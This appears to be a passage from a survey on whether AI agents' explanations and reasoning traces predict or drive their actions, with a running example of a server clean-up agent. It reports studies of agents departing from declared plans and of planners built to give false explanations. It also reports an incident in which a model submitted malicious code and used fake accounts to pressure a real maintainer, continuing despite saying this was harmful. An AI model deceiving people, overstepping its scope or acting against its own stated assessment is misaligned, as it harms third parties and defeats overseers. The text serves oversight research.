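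To see how this works, suppose an employee thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the agent wants to free space, a 45 per cent chance that it wants to clear out old files and a 10 per cent chance that it is doing something else. The agent's first command sorts the folders by size. Say the employee gives that command a probability of 0.6 under the first goal, 0.05 under the second and 0.1 under the unknown one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "free space" rises to

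$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.6}{0.45 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

If freeing space is the true goal, the command is very legible. It is also explicable, since the probability of the unknown hypothesis falls to about 3 per cent. But it isn't very predictable if the agent might next delete the largest folder, compress it or move it. Suppose the first command had instead listed the staff's email accounts, a command with a probability of 0.001 under either familiar goal. The probability of the unknown hypothesis would rise to about 92 per cent, which is a good reason to stop the agent and ask.

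Explicable behaviour can be less efficient. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a rescue robot can take its most efficient route and explain three changes to the map, or it can clear away rubble, take a route closer to the one its commander expects and explain only one change. A setting in the planner determines how much efficiency it gives up for a shorter explanation.

These properties also depend on the goals the observer has in mind. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent could achieve the goal the observer expects while really doing something else. Its behaviour could then be perfectly explicable and predictable even though the observer was wrong about its purpose.

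### Do people understand these explanations?

Sreedharan and colleagues report two user studies, both set in a damaged building where a robot and its human commander have different maps. In the first, 22 students played the robot and justified 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 students who could explain as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. The other ten, who had to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the smallest sufficient explanation. This is only weak evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting each other's models, because the task told the students to correct the map. The students were also more sure that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added comparisons of the routes' costs.

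In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan for each of 12 maps and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and asking for an explanation used up 5. People who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to give the correct answer. The analysis doesn't compare them with people who judged the same plans without an explanation, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. The theory predicted that people would ask for an explanation when the plan was not the best on their own map, but about 40 per cent of the time they didn't. When the plan was the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time.

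Every plan in the game worked, which is the study's most serious limitation for someone approving deletions. Players were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, but they never saw one, so the study can't show whether the explanations would help people catch a bad plan. Most players still strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

### A correct explanation from a wrong model

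A planner's explanation shows that the plan follows from the model, but the model may be wrong. If an outdated inventory lists a second copy of the backup folder that someone erased last month, the planner will delete the folder straight away. A validator will confirm that the plan works in the model, and a proof will confirm that it is optimal there. "A second copy exists" would be a faithful explanation of the plan, but false. Sreedharan and colleagues say that the robot's model need not be true, and that the robot can only explain its plan in terms of what it believes.

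The goal and the costs can be wrong too. If the model has no precondition about copies and assigns no cost to losing the ability to restore data, deleting the only backup may well be the lowest-cost way to free space. A proof checker would find no mistake in the explanation. Still, the employee can see which facts the plan relies on and can look for the second copy before approving the deletion.

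A designer can also build a planner that lies. The standard method only allows corrections that agree with the planner's own model, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a rescuer who takes a winding route because rubble blocks several passages. A true explanation would have to mention all of the rubble. Saying that the door on the left is blocked is shorter and makes the route look sensible, but it is false. Similarly, a planner could tell the employee about a second copy that isn't in its model. Someone who can read the model would catch this lie by looking the fact up, but would have to check the archive itself to catch an honest error in the model.

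Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about such cases. Many accepted white lies in explanations. Most did not accept them if the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot. People were more accepting of an explanation that was true but had played no part in the planning. When both teammates were human, only 15 per cent objected to one, and support was stronger when a robot gave the explanation. Someone approving an action has reason to be stricter, because such an explanation doesn't show what would change the agent's choice.

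### When a language model imitates the search

A language model can learn to write out the steps of an A* search before it gives a plan. These steps look like a record of a search, but the model generates them one token at a time, like any other text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps should be read as a record of a search. They trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with an A* trace and a correct path. The traces had a fixed format, so a program could replay every step and check whether it was a legal move in the search.

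One model solved 80 per cent of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and 97.7 per cent of its correct paths came with a valid trace. A second model trained on mazes with loops, and 81 per cent of its correct paths had a valid trace. A further experiment used mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. The model solved only 16 per cent of the hardest ones, and barely half of those correct paths had a valid trace.

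Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that every maze came with the trace of a different maze. Models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. Yet the first kind of model now solved 83 per cent of its mazes, slightly more than with correct traces, while a model trained on paths alone solved 10 per cent. On the mazes with loops, the success rate was 89 per cent with swapped traces and 56 per cent with correct ones. So in these models, most of the benefit of writing a trace came from something other than the search it described.

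Rewarding the models for better answers didn't reliably improve the traces either. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces solved 89 per cent of the mazes with loops, up from 56, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 per cent. The other model's traces stayed about 98 per cent valid on its own kind of maze. Trace length wasn't a reliable sign of careful work either, because it closely tracked the difficulty of familiar mazes but not of unfamiliar ones, where the two were unrelated.

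These results are weaker evidence against ordinary traces than they may seem. The validity test is so strict that a single malformed step makes the whole trace invalid, even if the model used the rest of it. The swapping experiment shows that a model can benefit from a meaningless trace, but not that a model with meaningful traces ignores them. In about 8 per cent of the first model's responses, the trace followed every rule of the search, but the model then gave a different path from the one the trace had found. This is more worrying for someone reading the trace.

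Small models trained for a single task may not represent large reasoning models, which learn from vast amounts of human text before they learn to reason. An appendix to *Beyond Semantics* gives some support to this concern. Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from general text, and trained it further on 50,000 mazes with traces in plain English. When trained on correct traces, the model produced a valid trace with every correct path on the three kinds of maze without loops. On the hardest of those three, it solved 99 per cent of mazes, compared with 78 per cent when trained on paths alone and 77 per cent when trained on swapped traces. Training on swapped traces gave worse results than training on paths alone for four of the five kinds of maze.

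Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than it had before the extra training. But the model trained on paths alone also did far better, which suggests that the swapped traces contributed nothing. On one kind of maze with loops, even correct traces lowered the score, from 62 to 53 per cent, and only a third of the correct paths had valid traces.

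*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that models did almost as well on multiplication and similar problems when their traces contained only numbers and symbols, so the stored results mattered more than the words around them. By contrast, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Valmeekam's group, argues against treating traces as thinking at all. The maze experiments support a narrower claim, also made in *Beyond Semantics*, that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. To find out whether this is true of a particular large model, researchers can change its traces and observe what it does.

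In the meantime, Valmeekam and colleagues recommend having something other than the model verify its decisions. A deployer can do this for the backup folder without a classical planner. The software that runs the delete command can first check for a second copy that matches the original, and refuse to continue if there isn't one, regardless of what the agent has written.

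## Measuring whether the explanation predicts the action

A software check for a second copy prevents one mistake that the deployer anticipated. For other actions, an approver still depends partly on what the agent writes. The most basic test of that text is whether people who read it predict the agent's actions better than people who don't. A deployer can measure this from recorded runs, without access to the model's internals.

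### Simulation gain

Simulation gain is the share of actions that readers predict correctly with the text, minus the share they predict correctly without it:

$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

To measure this for the server agent, the deployer holds out a few hundred recorded episodes, each covering one clean-up job. Nobody should have used these episodes to write the agent's instructions or give the readers practice. A tester cuts each episode off just before a command and asks a reader to pick the command from a fixed list, such as deleting the backup folder, emptying the cache, compressing the logs or stopping to ask. Some readers see the employee's request, the list of folders and the earlier commands. Others also see the explanation. No reader sees the same episode twice.

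A third group sees an explanation from a different episode. This control measures how much of the gain comes from general effects, since any explanation might make readers think harder or teach them that this agent tends to go for large folders. The swapped explanation should come from a similar job, because one that mentions folders readers can't see would only confuse them.

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. Readers predict 61 per cent of 200 episodes correctly without the explanation and 83 per cent of another 200 with it, so the gain is 22 points. The 95 per cent margin of error is

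$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{200} + \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{200}} \approx 0.085$$

or about 8.5 points either way. If readers with swapped explanations score 64 per cent, then 19 of the 22 points depend on having the right text. The formula treats the episodes as independent, so the real margin is wider if many of them are nearly the same job.

The gain also depends on how predictable the agent is without the explanation. If it deletes the largest folder in 95 per cent of episodes, readers can score 95 per cent by always guessing that, and no explanation can add more than 5 points. The test therefore needs plenty of episodes in which the agent did something else. Researchers can also divide the gain by the largest gain possible. In the invented example, readers without the text got 39 per cent wrong, and the text reduced that by 22 points, which is 56 per cent of the possible gain.

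A text that names the next action gets a high score for a trivial reason. If the explanation reads "deleting the backup folder to free space", readers will predict the deletion almost every time, but the approver could have learned the same thing from the command. The tester can black out such phrases, or ask about something the text doesn't state, such as what the agent will do three commands later or what it would do in different circumstances. To test the latter, the tester shows the reader the original case, the agent's choice and its explanation, and asks what the agent would do if the files were from last week or if the disk had plenty of space. The tester then runs the agent on the altered case to check the prediction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls prediction on the original case forward simulation and prediction on an altered case counterfactual simulation.

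The explanation "Removes old files no longer needed" would score well on the altered version if the agent spared newer files. It would score badly if the agent picked the folder for its size, because readers would wrongly expect new dates to save the folder. A high score doesn't prove that the text influenced the decision, because an explanation written after the command can also predict behaviour very well. To learn whether the text drives the action, a tester has to change the text itself.

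### How much explanations help with altered cases

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the counterfactual test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models made two-way choices, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, depending on the model, which was 11 to 37 per cent of the largest possible gain. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead.

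Mayne and colleagues also used a stricter control than a swapped episode. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. For the GPT-5 models, the replacements achieved 31.7 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 35.9 per cent for the original explanations. For the Claude 4.5 models, the figures were 28.0 and 30.2 per cent. Mayne and colleagues see this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The difference is consistent across families but small, so most of the benefit came from information another model could have given after seeing only the case and the answer.

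In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car carrying on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It let the car carry on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. An average gain in prediction accuracy doesn't show these cases, so a deployer should also count how often an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

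*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a less favourable result when it looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Five models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how two Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. They did no better with the Qwen models' explanations than with the transcript alone. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

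The two results may differ because the readers started with different information. A line of patient data gives few clues about how a model will weigh it, so an explanation can add a lot, whereas a transcript may already contain most of the clues. An agent's log is more like the transcript, so readers who don't get the explanation should still see everything else the approver would see.

The measured gain also depends on whether the readers are people or language models. Language models can make thousands of predictions at low cost, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation, for example by working out the answer themselves. The measured gain could then be close to zero even if the explanation would have helped a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both kinds of reader. A deployer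 whose approvers are people should include at least some people in the test, though someone who predicts an action well may still make a poor decision about whether to approve it.

### Predicting from the decision or from the reasons

An explanation often contains both a decision and the reasons for it, and one may predict the action much better than the other. Wang (2026) separated the two in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands. With some prompts, the model had to reason, write a line such as "DECISION: call", and then give its action in JSON.

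Wang compared the decision with the action in two ways:

| Model | Mismatch, decision read from the tag | Mismatch, decision inferred from free text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | Not measurable |

The free-text method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. But a player may write "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and this kind of search often picks the wrong option. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. DeepSeek's reasoning was in a separate field, which left almost nothing to search. The rates of 22 and 26 per cent therefore mostly reflect a bad measuring method. To measure how often an agent departs from its stated intention, it is better to have the agent state that intention in a fixed format.

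The low rates are reliable but not very surprising, because the tag names the next action and the model writes that action just after it, with the tag in its context. DeepSeek left out the tag in 38 per cent of its responses, and the 1.4 per cent rate excludes those.

The step from the reasons to the decision was less reliable. To study it, Wang had the model write down its equity (the hand's estimated chance of winning), the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are the chance of winning at which a call breaks even. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, they are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and correctly restated the rule, under which it should have raised. It then decided to call, saying that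 its hand was only marginally strong. Its action would have matched its stated decision, but a reader who had only the numbers and the rule would have predicted a raise.

Wang could read every part of Haiku's answer for 1,928 decisions. Of these, 62.1 per cent agreed with a reference action calculated from 500 simulated deals per decision. Wang could analyse 653 of the disagreements in detail. In 37.8 per cent of these, Haiku had misjudged its equity by more than 0.15. In 33.4 per cent, its estimates were reasonable but its decision broke its own rule. The other 28.8 per cent were close calls. Haiku broke its own rule in about 11 per cent of all its decisions, compared with 3 per cent for DeepSeek, whose mistakes came mainly from poor estimates of its equity.

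Of Haiku's misapplications, 99.5 per cent were on the cautious side, which Wang attributes to hedging. But the rule may explain part of this pattern. The rule prescribes a raise whenever the equity is clearly above the pot odds, and no action is bolder than a raise, so every departure from that instruction counts as cautious. The rule is also a crude approximation of good poker, so some of the calls may have been sensible. Even so, they broke the rule the model had just stated, so the stated rule did not predict them.

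In a further run, Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not add caveats about the quality of its hand. This cut the share of decisions with a misapplied rule from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent and raised agreement with the reference from 60.6 to 68.8 per cent. Giving the models the rule without asking them to write out the steps had not reliably improved their play.

The server agent could use the same format. It would state whether the folder has a second copy, the rule that it may delete only folders with a second copy, and its decision. The software could then check the stated facts separately and block any deletion that doesn't follow from those facts and the rule. This would catch an agent that wrote "no second copy found" and decided to delete the folder anyway. A paragraph of free text would be much harder to check automatically.

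### Whether agents follow their plans

Approving a plan means predicting several actions at once. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then carry it out one action at a time, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The tasks included chores in a simulated house (ALFWorld), jobs on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). A program then checked whether the model had carried out every step of its plan in order.

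Depending on the model, 12 to 27 per cent of runs passed on the household and software tasks, 28 to 45 per cent on Mind2Web, and 42 to 68 per cent on WebArena. Models were much less likely to keep to longer plans. On WebArena, Qwen3.6 kept to 66 per cent of its shortest plans but only 5 per cent of those with more than ten steps.

These figures make the agents look less predictable than they were, because a plan counts as failed if even one step is missing. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would complete 66 per cent of four-step plans but only 28 per cent of twelve-step plans. Some departures from the plan are also sensible, as when an agent finds the object it wants in the first drawer and doesn't open the second.

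In another way, the check is too lenient for someone approving a plan, because it allows extra actions between the planned steps. If the server agent announced that it would list the folders, empty the cache and check the free space, a run in which it did all three and also deleted the backup folder would still pass. A deployer should therefore count unplanned actions separately from skipped steps, and pay most attention to unplanned actions that are hard to undo.

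Nobody had approved these plans, and an agent might follow a plan more closely if its instructions required it to. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software under eight variations of a plan. Periodically reminding the agent of the plan reduced violations and improved results, but a poor plan was worse than none, so closer adherence helps only if the plan is good. Oota and colleagues instead used separate programs to control how the agent carried out each type of plan. This raised success from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on the software repairs. For the server, the equivalent would be software that runs only the commands in the approved plan and requests approval for any others.

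### Asking the agent what it would do

The employee could also ask the agent, before giving it the job, whether it would ever delete the only copy of a folder. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how accurate such answers are. They used nine sets of tests to measure how often 12 models behaved in certain ways, such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and giving up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the models to predict these rates for different situations.

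When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what it did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's behaviour. The models seem to have known something about how AI systems behave, but little specific to themselves. Larger models were no better at predicting their own behaviour.

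The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting less harmful behaviour when a question was about them than when the same question was about a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, though it sometimes did. Asking which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour worked better than asking for a rate, with a correlation of 0.22 from the description alone.

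This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' own explanations were more useful than explanations from other models, but the tasks were different. Mayne and colleagues used a model's explanation of its answer in one case to predict its answer in a very similar one, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for general rates, often without a specific case. A model's explanation may contain useful information about a decision it is making even if the model can't predict how it generally behaves. The advantage Mayne and colleagues found was also small enough that a coarser test could easily miss it.

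The average *behaviour* of the other models was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. A deployer who wants to know when the agent is likely to misbehave may therefore learn more from published tests of similar models than from asking the agent. Testing the agent itself on invented scenarios was a surprisingly weak predictor (0.14), although it was a much stronger one on one set of tests about serious misconduct by agents (0.56). This is another reason to test on a close copy of the real server.

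Asking the agent at the moment of the action can also fail, even though the agent then has all the details in front of it. One example is an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting the code.

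Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident, starting just before the model submitted the code. They used the summary that the model had kept to track its earlier work, and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the exercise. From the same summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it a direct question about the maintainer. Another program simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

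With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack (which includes preparing one) in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, though it may have recognised the test.

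The size of the gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In another experiment, they asked Mythos 5 after every turn of the attack. The further the attack had gone, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. In most of those runs, what it had seen since the start suggested that the maintainer was real.

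A direct question gives the model new input that draws its attention to harm, which the task may not do. The model's answer can then be its honest assessment without guiding its next command. The replays all involved a cybersecurity exercise with an attack already under way, so they don't show how often an ordinary office agent would behave like this.

A deployer can run the same kind of test on the server agent by making two copies of its state just before the deletion. One copy is asked "would deleting this folder harm anyone?", and the other continues the job on a disposable server. The deployer repeats this enough times, wording the question in several ways, to count how often one copy says the deletion would harm someone while the other carries it out. If that happens regularly, the agent's assurance that a deletion is harmless is no reason to approve the command.

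## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the action

To find out whether a reasoning trace drives the action, a tester changes the trace, keeps everything else the same and runs the agent again from that point. If $x$ is everything the model read before it began to reason, $t$ its trace and $t'$ the edited trace, the tester compares the action probabilities $p(a \mid x, t)$ and $p(a \mid x, t')$. The trace can be edited in several ways, and the meaning of a changed action depends on the kind of edit.

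### Five ways to edit a trace

Most of these tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who used the first four edits in this table:

| Edit | Procedure | Quantity measured | If it changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | Keep the first few sentences and force an answer | Share of answers that match the full trace's answer | The missing part mattered, or the model copes badly with a broken trace | The model had probably settled on its answer by then |
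| Insert an error | Make one sentence wrong and let the model continue | Share of answers that match the original | The model used that sentence | The model ignored the error or corrected it |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy | The wording may carry information a reader can't see | The ordinary meaning is probably enough |
| Filler | Replace the trace with dots | Accuracy, compared with having no trace | If accuracy rises, the model gains from computation the text doesn't describe | Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of a trace |
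| Swap | Insert the trace from a case that differs in one fact | Share of actions that fit the inserted trace | The trace outweighs the facts of the case | The action probably comes from the case itself |

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. When they inserted errors into the traces, the tasks ranked in nearly the same order by how much the answer depended on the trace. Replacing the trace with dots never raised accuracy above the level the model reached with no trace. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy. They paraphrased only the beginning of each trace, because the last sentences usually state the answer.

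Removing part of a trace can make its content seem more important than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene. Removing part of the trace changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real trace brought decisions closer to the original ones, so the content also had some influence. The type of filler also matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." because earlier work found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

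### The locked files

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran the swap test on an agent with a job much like the server clean-up. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. The first message listed the locked files. Later messages reported that a background job had switched a file from locked to unlocked or the reverse, but not which, so the agent had to work out the file's current state from the history.

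Mouseli and Moayedi used two small open-weight models that can either reason first or act directly. When Qwen3-8B acted directly, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks, compared with about 2 per cent when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent with reasoning. In a separate test on saved histories, each model's own reasoning again produced a large drop, but a string of dots of the same length did not. Fluent reasoning from a different episode didn't make attempts any safer.

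For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. Each model wrote a trace for both versions, and the traces then changed places:

| What the model had to go on | Qwen3-8B moved the file | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file |
|---|---|---|
| File locked, no trace | 4 of 114 pairs | 9 of 104 pairs |
| File locked, its own trace | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
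| File locked, trace written for the unlocked version | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
| File unlocked, its own trace | 45 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. With the same traces and a file that really was unlocked, it moved the file in only 45 pairs and chose some other command in the rest. With the trace held fixed, changing the history therefore altered whether the file moved in at most two pairs, so the model did almost exactly what the trace implied.

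Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. Mouseli and Moayedi infer that the action follows the trace's conclusions and plan. Testing a trace by altering one fact may therefore mislead, since the rest of the text may still point to the original action. Their inference also makes the swap result less surprising, because a model whose trace ends with a plan to move the file only has to carry out what it has just written, as Wang's poker models did after stating their decisions.

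In a harder version, the background job had switched the lock once, so the stated value was out of date. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own trace and in 39 with the swapped one. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 7 of 303 pairs with its own trace and in 12 with the swapped one. The swap had very little room to show an effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in only 12 pairs even when the file was unlocked and the trace was its own. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that this model fails to follow its trace.

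Notes from earlier turns can also drive actions. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it moved the file in 31 cases with the notes and 10 without them. When it had the notes and reasoned again before acting, it still moved the file in 21. A server agent that noted "second copy confirmed" on Monday could therefore delete the only remaining copy on Friday if the other had been lost in between.

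*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found that edits to the reasoning strongly redirected an agent's preferred action, this time in a grid world. The agent's preference usually settled well before the trace ended, so an edit near the end may come too late to change it.

### Measuring single steps and single layers

Counting changed actions misses cases in which an edit makes the model less sure but doesn't change its choice. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measure the margin $m$ between the score of the correct answer and the score of its closest rival, before softmax turns scores into probabilities. Their measure, normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that disappears when one step of the trace is wrong:

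$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A value of 0 means the error made no difference, and a negative value means it made the model more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues first divide each model's margins by a constant specific to that model, to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out of the ratio.

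In one example, the researchers changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", removed every later step and measured the margin again. On school mathematics problems, NLDD was about 96 for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B. On logic puzzles, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma still answered 99 per cent of the puzzles correctly, so its right answers evidently didn't depend on the intact trace.

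The method also removes the later steps, so a high score may be due to their absence rather than the error. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean the earlier steps were already enough. They also report that influence peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through a trace and then fades, but the peaks in their own results range from 63 to 100 per cent. An approver therefore shouldn't skip the end of a trace because of the reported fade.

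Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, edit the model's activations instead of its text. They run the model with and without a trace. In the run with the trace, they pick one layer and overwrite the activations at the trace's positions with activations from the other run. They then measure how far the log-probability of the answer drops, $\Delta_{\text{trace}}$. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the trace, which gives $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Unless both drops are tiny, the index for that layer is essentially

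$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

Drops of 3 and 1 would give an index of 0.5. On general-knowledge questions, the index averaged 0.082 across layers for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4 and 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B.

Qwen3-8B is the same model that moved locked files when it was given the wrong trace, so a score near zero on one task doesn't show that a model ignores its reasoning on others. The average also dilutes any influence concentrated in a few layers. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may have already copied information from the trace to other positions, so overwriting the trace's activations can't remove it.

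### Robots that reason before they move

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness in self-driving models in terms of such edits. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right, and the model must have no way to recover the original path directly from the camera image. They considered this impractical to use in training, so they trained a critic to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the path were consistent. A driving model trained with this critic gave fully consistent responses 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.4 per cent after training for an accurate path alone. Consistency is necessary for their kind of faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since the model may still choose the path without using the written reasoning.

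They also added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. This changes the situation rather than the trace, and tests whether the reasoning and the path respond together. For the model trained with the critic, the reasoning responded appropriately in 18.2 per cent of scenes and the path in 31.8 per cent. Both responded, and matched, in only five scenes (7.6 per cent). If the two responses were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of scenes. One of the other models wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

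*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) edited the reasoning traces of a robot model called DeepThinkVLA. The robot succeeded at 89 per cent of its tasks with correct reasoning, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasoning. The edits still changed its gripper commands in 19 to 27 per cent of cases, but the direction the robot moved was unrelated to what the new text claimed. A tester should therefore count an action as following the text only if it changes in the way the new text implies. The result may not hold for other robots, since *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that swapping the names of objects in another model's reasoning did more damage than any of six other corruptions.

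### Why harder tasks make the text matter more

One pass through a model's layers has a fixed depth, so the model must write down intermediate results to solve a hard enough task, and its answer then depends on that text. Emmons and colleagues (2025) therefore argued that traces become monitorable when a task is too hard to solve without them. On easier tasks, the trace may only justify an answer the model has already computed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) follows this argument by evaluating traces only on tasks hard enough to require them.

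In Lanham and colleagues' tests, answers generally depended more on the trace when it improved accuracy more. The trace raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent on the algebra problems, where it often changed the answer, but accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96 per cent with or without it. When models added up lists of numbers, the trace changed more answers on harder sums and in smaller models, so dependence found in one model may disappear in a more capable successor. A set of logic questions was an exception. The trace improved accuracy there by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

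Training also affects how often reasoning changes a model's answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after reasoning on questions that mostly needed common sense or analysis. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's traces changed their answers 65 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary chat models and 24 per cent for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

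Even when a model needs its trace, the trace may omit something that influenced the answer. The server agent might need its written subtotals and still choose the backup folder because the folder's name contains "old". Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a similar problem when Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions. They took cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, and removed one fact about the patient at a time. If the model is right in 50 per cent of runs with a fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. By this calculation, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, but the traces almost never gave it as a reason.

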